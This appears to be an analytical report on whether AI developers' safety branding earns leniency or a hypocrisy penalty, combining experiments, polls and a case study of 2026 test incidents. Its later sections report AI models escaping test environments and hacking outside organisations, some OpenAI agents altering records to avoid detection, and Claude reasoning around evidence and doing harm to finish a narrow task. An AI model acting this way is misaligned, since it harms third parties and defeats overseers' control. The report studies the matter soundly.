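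But Monsanto started with worse ratings, so Clorox could have fallen further and still ended up better liked. The change in ratings is the right measure of the hypocrisy penalty, but a buyer choosing between two suppliers will care more about their final ratings. Clorox and Monsanto also differ in many ways besides their rank in a poll, so comparing only these two can't separate the effect of reputation from everything else people associate with bleach and pesticides.

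### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, but they used different kinds of bad news. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the company had given the money, and the later bad news did not make that untrue. In those by Lewin and Warren, the bad news disputed the company's account of itself. A good record may therefore protect a company when the failure does not contradict that record, but a company that has described itself favorably may be hurt once people learn that the description was wrong.

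An AI incident can happen even though the developer tested the model well, because the model did something nobody foresaw. It can also reveal that the developer skipped tests it had advertised, which means its good record was partly false. People outside the company often can't tell which has happened, and their guess will depend on what they already think of the developer.

The reason a company gives for its good works may also matter. Lewin and Warren cite research by Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2021), who found that people saw more hypocrisy in companies that gave moral reasons for responsible conduct than in those that gave business reasons. Anthropic's remark that "the market agrees" with its approach might therefore make it seem slightly less hypocritical, though on Godfrey's theory the remark would also earn it less goodwill.

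Evidence from real companies is also mixed. Ioannou and colleagues (2023) found that greenwashing (exaggerating how green a company is) did less damage to customer satisfaction when the company had a reputation for capability. Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020) found in *Shame on who?* that most companies' reputations barely changed after accusations of irresponsible behaviour. The most responsible companies lost standing when a court established that they were at fault, while the least responsible were more likely to lose it over accusations that no court had confirmed. People may give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt until its fault is established.

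### One formula for both effects

The two mechanisms can be combined in a simple formula:

change in blame = k × (p·c·d − g·r)

The result is the difference in blame between a developer with a safety reputation and a comparable developer without one. It is positive when the hypocrisy penalty outweighs the leniency, and negative when the leniency outweighs the penalty.

The share of the audience that knows the brand, k, matters because people who have never heard a developer's claims can't feel betrayed by them or give credit for them. The strength of the claim is c, the domain match is d, and r is how strongly people believe that the developer's motives are sincere. All four range from 0 to 1. The weights p and g convert the promise and the goodwill into points of blame, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100.

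Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so all the numbers in the table are invented. In the first three rows, the strength of the claim adds p·c = 16 points before adjusting for domain match.

| Invented case | Penalty, p·c·d | Goodwill, g·r | Change among people who know the brand | Change in a public where k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in the promised domain (d = 1) | 16 | 10 | +6 | +1.8 |
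| Loosely related failure (d = 0.25) | 4 | 10 | −6 | −1.8 |
| Failure in the promised domain, motives in doubt | 16 | 4 | +12 | +3.6 |
| Developer with no safety claims and no goodwill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the same developer gets 6 extra points of blame for breaking its central promise and 6 fewer for an unrelated embarrassment. The penalty and the leniency cancel out when d = g·r ÷ (p·c), which is 10 ÷ 16, or 0.625, in this example. Greater trust in the developer's motives raises that threshold, while stronger claims lower it, so that more kinds of failure bring a penalty.

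The experiments support the formula's components better than its exact form. Chen and colleagues found that goodwill protects less when the domains match, whereas the formula keeps goodwill constant and lets the penalty grow. Both versions make a failure in the promised domain relatively worse, but only the formula allows such a failure to leave a trusted company worse off than an unknown one. Chen and colleagues' experiments give no example of that.

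### What the formula predicts

If the formula is roughly right, a safety-branded developer should fare worse relative to its rivals when its model behaves dangerously than when the company gets into trouble over copyright or pay. If people judged it equally harshly in both cases, that would suggest they dislike the company for some other reason. But whether an incident falls within the domain of a promise is partly a matter of interpretation. A leaked file is a security failure, and whether it breaks a promise about catastrophic risk depends on how broadly people understood the word "safety".

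Reactions of either sort should be strongest among people who know the claims, such as technology journalists, safety advocates and regulators. Among the general public, they may be too small to detect. Suppose a survey asks 500 people about each of two developers, and the blame ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Chance alone could produce a difference of 3 points, enough to hide the 1.8-point difference in the example. A public poll that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence against a hypocrisy penalty among specialists.

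A developer that promises little should get neither leniency nor a hypocrisy penalty. xAI, whose claims about safety are much less prominent than its claims about truth, should receive roughly the blame that the harm itself attracts. If it receives more, distrust itself probably adds blame, as one would expect from the findings of Nardella and colleagues on unconfirmed accusations.

Two audiences can also react to the same incident in opposite ways. If p·c·d is 16, people who give the developer no credit for sincerity add 16 points of blame, while admirers whose trust subtracts 20 points end up assigning 4 points less. Where opinion about a developer follows party lines, a public average could hide both reactions.

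A developer that admits a weakness before an incident makes a more modest claim, which lowers c, and may seem more sincere, which raises r. Both changes reduce the penalty. An admission after an incident can change only r, and people may discount it if the company had no choice. Lewin and Warren cite research by Fennis and Stroebe (2014) in which volunteering bad news helped companies with weak reputations, so even a prompt disclosure may do less for a developer that people already trusted. A developer can also lower c through strategic silence, by saying less about its good practices.

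### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is severity, since it adds or removes the same number of points after a leaked file as after a death. If an unbranded developer would get 10 points of blame for a leak, 6 points of leniency would remove most of them, but the same 6 points would hardly matter to a company facing 90. The effects may also grow or shrink as the harm gets worse. Chen and colleagues tested only failures that participants judged moderately bad, and suggest that a serious enough transgression can make people reinterpret the earlier good deeds.

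The formula also treats each incident separately, although one failure can change the values that apply to the next. A first lapse may leave people's belief in a developer's sincerity at 0.5, and a third may push it to 0.2. Publicity from earlier incidents also raises k, as more people learn what the developer had promised. The quantities are linked even before an incident, since a prominent advertising campaign raises both k and c and may lower r if it looks like boasting.

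People's interests affect their judgment too. Chen and colleagues suggest that customers who can't easily replace a product may avoid seeing hypocrisy in its maker, because they need to justify using it. A business that has built its software around one developer's model might be similarly forgiving. Chen and colleagues also wonder whether good works protect companies in stigmatised industries such as tobacco. People may assume bad motives in those industries from the start, which would put r close to zero for every company.

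Politics is harder to include because it affects both who accuses a developer of hypocrisy and who believes the accusation. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people usually call someone a hypocrite to dismiss a message that threatens them. Developers that warn about catastrophe or ask for regulation give their opponents a reason to do this, and any incident provides an opportunity. Some accusers will never have believed the developer's promise, so the number of accusations is a poor measure of how many people feel deceived.

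## Whether the public can tell AI developers apart

Both leniency and the hypocrisy penalty depend on k, the share of an audience that knows what a developer has claimed. No pollster seems to have asked Americans which AI company claims to be the most careful. The closest evidence comes from surveys of whether people have heard of a company and whether they have any opinion of it.

### Recognising a name

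In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT, 83 percent of Gemini, and 51 percent each of Claude and Grok. The survey listed each product with its maker's name, so someone who knew Anthropic but not Claude could still have selected Claude.

In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) report a March 2026 survey that showed 2,187 registered voters only the names of ten real technology companies and a fictional one, Moros. Just 1.8 percent claimed to have heard of Moros, which suggests that few people were bluffing or ticking boxes at random. Google was familiar to 96 percent, OpenAI to 74 percent, Anthropic to 47 percent and xAI to 15 percent. Many people who recognise Grok evidently don't know the name of the company behind it, and they may blame the chatbot or Elon Musk when something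 goes wrong.

Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. Some voters had probably learned the name from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the researchers didn't ask where people had heard of each company.

People can recognise a name without knowing what the company promises. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers to open questions, which 1,087 adults recorded in March and April. One question listed six AI companies, most with their products, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart, though the published summary gives no percentage. Several people praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. That fits Godfrey's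 view that costly acts build goodwill, but several people are a small share of 1,087.

A later question described the dispute with the Pentagon to all respondents, and people in both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. This is decent evidence of how people react once they are told about the dispute, but it doesn't show how many already knew about it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and only 14 percent chose Anthropic.

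### Trust in each brand

The best data on trust over time come from the polling company Morning Consult, which surveys people about AI brands every day. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares April 2025 with April 2026. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all, or have no opinion. Net trust is the share who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it. Monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people per brand.

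| Developer | Had heard of its product (Verasight) | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues) | No opinion on trust (Laughlin) | Change in net trust over a year (Laughlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 74% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Google (Gemini) | 83% | 96% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 67% | At least 92% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 51% | 47% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | 51% | 15% | 80% | −5.5 |
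| Character.AI | Not asked | Not asked | 64% | −2.5 |

Only 27 percent of adults had any view on whether to trust Anthropic, which is close to the k of 0.3 in the earlier invented example. The true k is probably lower, since some people with a view of Anthropic won't know that it markets itself on safety.

About 17 percent of all adults trusted Anthropic and 9 percent distrusted it, so roughly 65 percent of those with an opinion trusted it. The equivalent figures were 58 percent for OpenAI and 72 percent for Gemini. Gemini's figure is higher than Anthropic's even though Google makes milder safety claims, perhaps because people have used Google's other products for decades.

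Anthropic's gain of 1.4 points is too small to interpret. Even with 5,000 responses in each of the two months, chance could move its score by about 2 points and OpenAI's by about 3. xAI's fall is probably real even if the sample sizes were at the bottom of the range. It would take about 1,000 responses a month to distinguish Gemini's rise from chance, and about 2,000 for Meta AI's fall.

Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. Republicans and Democrats also differed much less in their views of Anthropic than of OpenAI. But according to The Washington Times (2026), this was the first year the poll included Anthropic, so it has no earlier ranking to show whether the company's reputation had risen or fallen.

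The brands differ less in customer satisfaction. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) surveyed 2,711 adults for *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) and scored Gemini at 76 out of 100, Microsoft's Copilot at 74, Claude and ChatGPT at 73, and Grok and Perplexity at 71. ACSI's *AI Platforms* gives 2026 as the first year of measurement. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that a YouGov survey covering March to July put Claude first among current and former users, with a net satisfaction score of 56.2 against 46.5 for Gemini. The two surveys used different scales and covered different months, which may explain the disagreement. Someone can also be satisfied with a chatbot because it writes good code without knowing whether its developer is careful.

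### Reputation or experience

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) comes closer to measuring reputation because it separates people who use a product from those who have only heard of it. It surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among respondents who ranked both products for trust, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 percent put it above Gemini.

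Only 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. ChatGPT and Gemini did better among their own non-users, at 54 and 60 percent. Claude's lower figure among non-users is not what one would expect if safety branding had won Anthropic the trust of the wider public.

Zou interprets the gap between users and non-users as trust that people gain through use. People who already trusted Anthropic may also have been more likely to try Claude, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Few people have first-hand experience with Claude. In February, 6 percent of adults said they had ever used it, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

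The public also doubts the whole industry's motives. In a separate Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, Laughlin found that only 13 percent agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed, 9 percent of respondents thought they were mainly meant to protect the public and 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic 2026).

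Someone who thinks AI companies are generally insincere could make an exception for Anthropic, but only if they know something about it. Most people probably know too little about the company to feel much goodwill that would soften their blame after an incident, or to remember much about a safety promise that would increase it.

### Whether opinion moved after incidents

Average net trust in the ten leading AI brands rose to about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin noted that the reversal coincided with bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. Because these headlines appeared around the same time, the average can't show which of them contributed to the fall, or whether any did.

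The changes for single brands are also hard to link to events. Grok produced sexualised images of women and children during the period of xAI's decline, but comparing one April with the next can't show when in the year its score fell. The fall may also reflect opinions of xAI's owner, since Slingshot Strategies found that people's reactions to Grok depended more on how they already felt about Musk than on the product. In the same twelve months, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and had both of the March leaks. Its flat score could mean that hardly anyone noticed these events, or that a gain from the refusal offset a loss from the leaks.

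Polls from the autumn of 2026 are even less informative about individual companies. In September, nearly three in four Americans said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm from AI, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Yet opinion of AI improved soon afterwards, despite reports that summer of AI models hacking outside companies. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put it at 46 percent favourable and 45 percent unfavourable in early October, compared with 42 and 51 a month before.

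Morning Consult may already have the data for a better test, because it collects responses daily. It could measure how trust in one developer changed from the weeks before an incident to the weeks after, then subtract the change in trust in rivals over the same period. This would still require a large sample, because so few people have an opinion of Anthropic.

### When one failure counts against every AI

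If people can't tell developers apart, one developer's failure may lower their opinion of all of them. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this kind of spillover for AI systems in two preregistered experiments.

The first had 720 participants, who read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at a workplace with a deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its own late work, and its coworkers suffered as a result. In the neutral version, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in various ways, and did the same for chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

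Reading about the bad chatbot raised the rating for chatbots in general from 2.74 to 3.93. Reading about the bad human assistant raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the wider groups were all AIs and all humans. A bad AI raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a large effect. A bad human barely changed the rating for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. This difference in how much opinions moved is the double standard in the paper's title. Participants still thought worse of humans than of AIs at the end.

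Ezal's own rating rose by 2.79 points when it was an AI, so the spillover to all AIs was about 40 percent as large as the direct effect. If the same pattern held for AI developers, an analyst who compared a failing company with its rivals after an incident would see a gap of 1.7 points but miss the 1.1 points that they had all lost. Comparisons between companies would therefore underestimate the total damage from an incident. The analyst could still use them to detect a hypocrisy penalty, but the first of two incidents would already have lowered people's opinion of all developers before the second occurred.

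Spillover also weakens the commercial case for being careful. A careful developer pays for precautions and still loses trust when a careless one fails, while the careless one bears only part of the harm its failures do to the industry. Safety branding can be an attempt to avoid this by persuading people that one company is different, but it only works on people who know which company is which. It might even make spillover worse, if people conclude from a failure at the careful company that the others must be more dangerous still. Manoli and colleagues didn't test this, because their story named no developer.

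The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory, because participants gave their ratings just after reading about an assistant that did harm on purpose, and most real incidents are more ambiguous. The brand data suggest that spillover between companies is at most partial, since trust in Gemini rose in the same year trust in xAI fell.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary what an AI developer has promised about safety and then measure how much people blame it for a failure, though several come close. One of the vignette studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked 209 participants how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user each deserved after a job applicant was turned down. The study varied how the system explained its decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) had mock jurors assess fault among a victim, a user and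 the company deploying the AI. Jurors considered whether each party should have prevented the harm because of its "role, promise, or prior warning", which mixes the effect of a promise with the effects of a role and a prior warning.

A suitable experiment would use an invented developer, because researchers can't randomly assign people's existing opinions of Anthropic or xAI. One group would read a neutral description of the company. A second would also read that it calls itself more careful than its rivals, and a third would read that claim and evidence of a costly act, such as giving up a large contract over safety. Within each group, some people would then read that the company's chatbot had encouraged a user to harm himself, others would read that the company had underpaid its contractors, and the rest would read no bad news.

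The combined formula predicts the following levels of blame, relative to a developer that had promised nothing.

| What people read about the developer | Its chatbot harms a user | It underpays contractors |
|---|---|---|
| A safety claim | More blame | About the same |
| A safety claim and a costly act | More or less, depending on which effect is stronger | Less blame |

The main outcome would be how much participants blame the developer, the chatbot and the user, each rated from 0 to 100. Participants should also say whether they think the company was insincere or merely incapable, a distinction Chen and colleagues make. Ratings of trust in the company, a named rival and AI developers in general would show whether the incident also affects trust in other developers. The groups given no bad news would show how much trust each description produces on its own.

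If blame ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 270 people in each of the nine groups, or roughly 2,450 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Detecting a 3-point difference would take four times as many.

The researchers should leave about a week between the description of the company and the news of its failure, because people rarely read a company's safety claims minutes before hearing that it failed. They could also quote the old promise in half of the news stories. If blame rose only among people who saw the quotation, the penalty would depend more on journalists repeating the promise than on the public remembering it. This comparison would also work with real companies, because researchers can randomly choose who is reminded of what Anthropic has said, even though they can't choose who already believes it.

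## Similar incidents at four developers: the test break-ins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar accidents within a few months of each other. The developers, or contractors working for them, were testing their models' hacking ability, and the models reached the open internet and entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Nobody has run an experiment on how safety branding affects reactions to such incidents, but the four firms rely on it to different degrees, so these accidents are the nearest thing to a matched comparison.

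Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible, and it later added that they had also used accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's cooperation.

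The admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found break-ins at three organisations, none of which had noticed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the word "undetected" in the opening sentence of its article.

Meta confirmed a break-in on August 5, blamed a "misconfiguration" during a test by Irregular, an outside security company, and promised a report (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Associated Press). Google was last, confirming a September report in the Wall Street Journal that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). It had been one of the few AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google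 is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date it became public | July 21 | July 30 | August 5 | About September 18 |
| Who revealed it | Hugging Face reported the attack, then OpenAI identified itself | Anthropic | Meta, in a statement | The Wall Street Journal, then Google confirmed it |
| Outside organisations | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Three, with a further incident added in September | One | Three |
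| The firm's explanation | "Hyperfocused" models broke out of a sealed test | A test wrongly left online; from August, also faults in the models | A test wrongly left online | A contractor's faulty test setup |
| Press framing | Axios: a breach "caused by" its model | The Philadelphia Inquirer: "undetected" hacks | Ortutay: "latest in a series" | Sabin: a "mishap" |
| Official response | Letters from House Democrats, a senator and state attorneys general | Letters from House Democrats | No similar letter known; one senator asked it to pause development | No similar letter known |

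OpenAI's case differs most from the others. Its models broke out of a sealed environment, whereas in the other three cases Irregular's tests already had an unintended internet connection. (OpenAI also had an incident in one of Irregular's tests, but reactions to it can't be separated from reactions to the Hugging Face attack.) Anthropic's and Google's cases are the most alike, with the same contractor, the same kind of error and three organisations each in the original reports. The two companies differ in how strongly they claim to be careful, but also in when the news came out and who broke it.

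### The same outlets on different firms

Outlets that covered both Anthropic and its rivals mostly did not give Anthropic harsher headlines, which suggests that journalists did not hold it to a higher standard. At Fox Business, one reporter covered both incidents in the best-matched pair. *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) uses nearly the same words as *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026), published seven weeks later. Only the Anthropic headline includes "says", probably because Anthropic had broken the news itself.

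The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) closely resembles the outlet's earlier one on OpenAI, which also used the word "escaped". This was unfair to Anthropic, whose post says that Claude never deliberately tried to escape. ABC also reported that Anthropic had described its models as having "broken out" of an isolated environment, but the post uses those words about OpenAI's models. Anthropic had listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, but ABC's readers would have learned little about them. The coverage looks more like spillover from OpenAI's case than a hypocrisy penalty.

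If anything, the AP was harder on Meta than on Anthropic. The first sentence of its Anthropic story, published by PBS as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), used the word "rogue" only for OpenAI's models. In Ortutay's headline a week later, Meta's break-in was "adding to worries about bots going rogue". Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise began with concern about whether developers can contain their systems. Meta makes weaker safety claims than Anthropic, so a hypocrisy penalty can't explain the stronger language. More likely, a third case made the problem look like a pattern.

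Engadget's reporter treated Meta and Google similarly. In *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Moon (2026) attributed the break-in to a "blunder" by Meta's testing partner. In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) blamed the partner again.

TechSpot treated the firms differently in how it described their disclosures. In *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026), it presented Meta as admitting a problem, while in the full headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), it accused Google of having "kept it quiet for months". How much blame Google deserves for the delay depends on when it found out about the break-ins. Anthropic's earliest incidents were also months old when it announced them, but it had found them six days before.

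The opening sentences also don't mention Anthropic's reputation. The Philadelphia Inquirer introduced it as the maker of the Claude chatbot, and the AP as a San Francisco company. Neither used anything like TechCrunch's "the careful AI company", although a model breaking into strangers' computers is much closer to what Anthropic warns about than a misplaced file is. Specialists' reactions varied. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the incidents similar to OpenAI's "albeit less impressive". Constellation Research, in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asked whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing". That suspicion seems tied to Anthropic's branding, since a firm known for warning about powerful AI can benefit from evidence that its own AI is powerful. But it comes from one analyst firm and concerns Anthropic's motives for disclosing the incidents,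 not a broken promise.

### The letters from Congress

On August 10, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic one. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 signatures across the two letters, but the article's summary incorrectly gives this as 51 Democrats.

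The letter to OpenAI (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) contains 23 questions, and the letter to Anthropic (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) contains 17. In both, the lawmakers called the events "deeply troubling", raised possible negligence and asked for full logs by August 24. They asked when each company had learned of the break-ins, whether anyone had warned it, and how often its models had overstepped their limits in the past year. They also asked whether each company would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before better safeguards were in place. Casar's staff seem to have worked from a template, because in the press release *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026), the members demand that OpenAI disclose more about Anthropic's models.

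The lawmakers accused one developer, OpenAI, of failing to keep its word. They asked how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. They wrote that OpenAI had promised better tests of how long models can act on their own and still lacked them nearly a year later. In the meantime, they said, it had released a model it rated high risk for cybersecurity without specific safeguards that the framework prescribed.

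The Anthropic letter, by contrast, mentions neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor any claim to be safer than rivals. Instead, the lawmakers used Anthropic's own research to question its explanation. Anthropic had argued that the models attacked real systems because they thought everything was simulated, citing the models' written reasoning as evidence. The lawmakers pointed to an earlier Anthropic paper, which found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way.

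These letters are evidence against a large hypocrisy penalty among politicians. They quoted OpenAI's commitments back at it but didn't do the same to Anthropic, even though Anthropic's failure bore directly on its central promise. The drafters may still have had Anthropic's reputation in mind. OpenAI's commitments may also have been easier to quote because they covered the relevant tests so specifically.

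Seven lawmakers signed only the OpenAI letter and none signed only the Anthropic one, which might suggest leniency toward Anthropic. If each had been equally likely to sign either letter alone, the chance of all seven choosing OpenAI's would be 1 in 128. The difference is probably not random, but it could have causes other than goodwill toward Anthropic. OpenAI's incident was worse, and Casar had been pressing for a hearing about it since July 29, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. His colleagues may therefore have had longer to sign the OpenAI letter.

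Any leniency didn't last into the next round of letters. Anthropic's reply was dated August 24, the deadline, and OpenAI's a week later. On September 2, Casar (2026) told Anthropic that its response was "insufficient", and Casar (2026) used the same word to OpenAI. Both letters end with the complaint that the company wasn't treating the incidents seriously enough. Casar also asked Anthropic, which wants to set the industry's standard, to commit to a technical report of "comparable depth" to OpenAI's, and asked whether it would hold back training runs as OpenAI had.

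No similar letter to Meta or Google has surfaced. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, described the Meta case in its newsletter but mentioned letters only to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The lawmakers could have included Meta, which had confirmed its break-in five days before they wrote. On the same day, Rep. Greg Casar's office released a request to the House speaker for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, but the request also described only the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Senator Bernie Sanders did ask Meta's chief executive, along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause work on new models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. The Trump administration had said very little in public about the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents.

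### Other explanations for the difference

Officials treated Anthropic more mildly than OpenAI but more harshly than Meta or Google. Anthropic therefore appears to have received leniency when compared only with OpenAI, and a penalty when compared only with Google. Some simpler explanations have to be ruled out before either difference can be attributed to safety branding.

OpenAI drew extra scrutiny partly because its incident became public first. On July 29, the day before Anthropic's disclosure, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, traced the incident to OpenAI's decisions in an open letter to Congress. But officials kept writing to OpenAI after Anthropic's disclosure. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent a letter on July 31, and a group of state attorneys general sent one on August 4 on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026). Their staff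 may have started drafting before Anthropic's disclosure, but that can't explain the letter Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released on September 9, which expressed "serious alarm" at new evidence about OpenAI's agents.

That evidence suggests severity mattered more than order. By Casar's account of the later investigations, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated, some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some had tried to alter records to avoid detection. Anthropic found a single model working alone in each run and no attempts at concealment. These differences would give a politician with no opinion of either brand good reason to pursue OpenAI harder.

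The number of victims explains much less. Google's models entered three companies, matching Anthropic's original count, but Google got no known letter. OpenAI got the most letters, though its only platform-level compromise was at Hugging Face. Meta may have been treated more leniently partly because it reported only one victim. Another reason may be that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had just reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests. The lawmakers cited those findings in both letters and had no equivalent for Meta.

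Self-disclosure seems to have affected the press and politicians differently. TechSpot criticised Google for its silence, but Google faced far less questioning in Washington than Anthropic, which had announced its break-ins itself, though without releasing the full logs. Some of the lawmakers' questions came from that announcement. They asked, for example, about Claude's failed attempts to obtain money during one break-in, which they knew about only because Anthropic had mentioned them. But Google's confirmation came more than five weeks after the letters, so timing may explain its lighter treatment more than its silence does.

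Fatigue is the remaining possible explanation. By September, Kerns was telling readers that "the details point to human error on this one", and Sabin's "mishap" is gentler than "breach". But if people had grown bored, the AP's language should have softened between its coverage of Anthropic and of Meta, and instead it got stronger. Fox Business barely changed its wording in seven weeks. Fatigue explains the lack of letters to Google better than it explains the headlines, but headlines can't show how many outlets had stopped covering the subject or how many readers had stopped caring.

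Severity probably explains most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, and timing explains much of the gap between Anthropic and Google. Reputation could also have had a modest effect on either gap. Since the incidents were directly covered by Anthropic's safety promise, the combined formula predicts a penalty unless people trusted Anthropic's motives enough to cancel it. The comparison shows no sign of a large net penalty among journalists. Among politicians, the one difference that might look like a penalty has other explanations.

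### When Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

Anthropic's account of its own incidents became less favourable over time. On July 30 it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, conceded two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way around inconvenient evidence and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

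On September 9 Anthropic went further and called the behaviour misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The lawmakers had made almost exactly this objection. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked. In a simulated version it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

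The August concession drew mixed reactions. TechSpot called it a "mea culpa" written in "classic corpo-speak". ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* was more generous than the facts allowed, presenting the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work as one of the company's new changes. Anthropic's post says this was part of an effort that began in April and had mostly finished by early summer. After the September assessment, noze, an Italian technology firm, stressed that Anthropic had contradicted its own July explanation.

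Politicians responded better to outside scrutiny than to developers' own admissions. The one friendly sentence in Casar's September letter to Anthropic welcomes the planned METR review. In his letter to OpenAI, Casar complained that the company's investigators, who included METR, had only six days of supervised access, and Blumenthal also objected to reported limits on auditing. But Casar treated Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 had "convinced itself" it was in a simulation as a further reason for concern. Casar's letters predate the September assessment and Blumenthal's objection appeared the same day, so they are evidence of how Congress received Anthropic's earlier candour, not the full retraction.

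The assessment was an admission after the fact, so it could at most make Anthropic seem more sincere, and the lawmakers' question had already made the company's first explanation harder to defend. It probably helped with readers who followed the details and saw that the company had published evidence against itself. To others, it may have made Anthropic look worse than Meta and Google, whose initial explanations blamed a badly configured test. Their models may have reasoned just as badly as Claude did, but outsiders can't tell without a similarly thorough investigation.

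## How journalists and safety advocates hold developers to their own words

Reporters who covered the test break-ins mostly left out what Anthropic had promised. That autumn, safety advocates and some journalists focused on those promises. They know the company's claims well and complain mostly about catastrophic risk, the danger Anthropic warns about most. If a hypocrisy penalty exists anywhere, it should therefore exist among these critics.

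### Promise, conduct and motive

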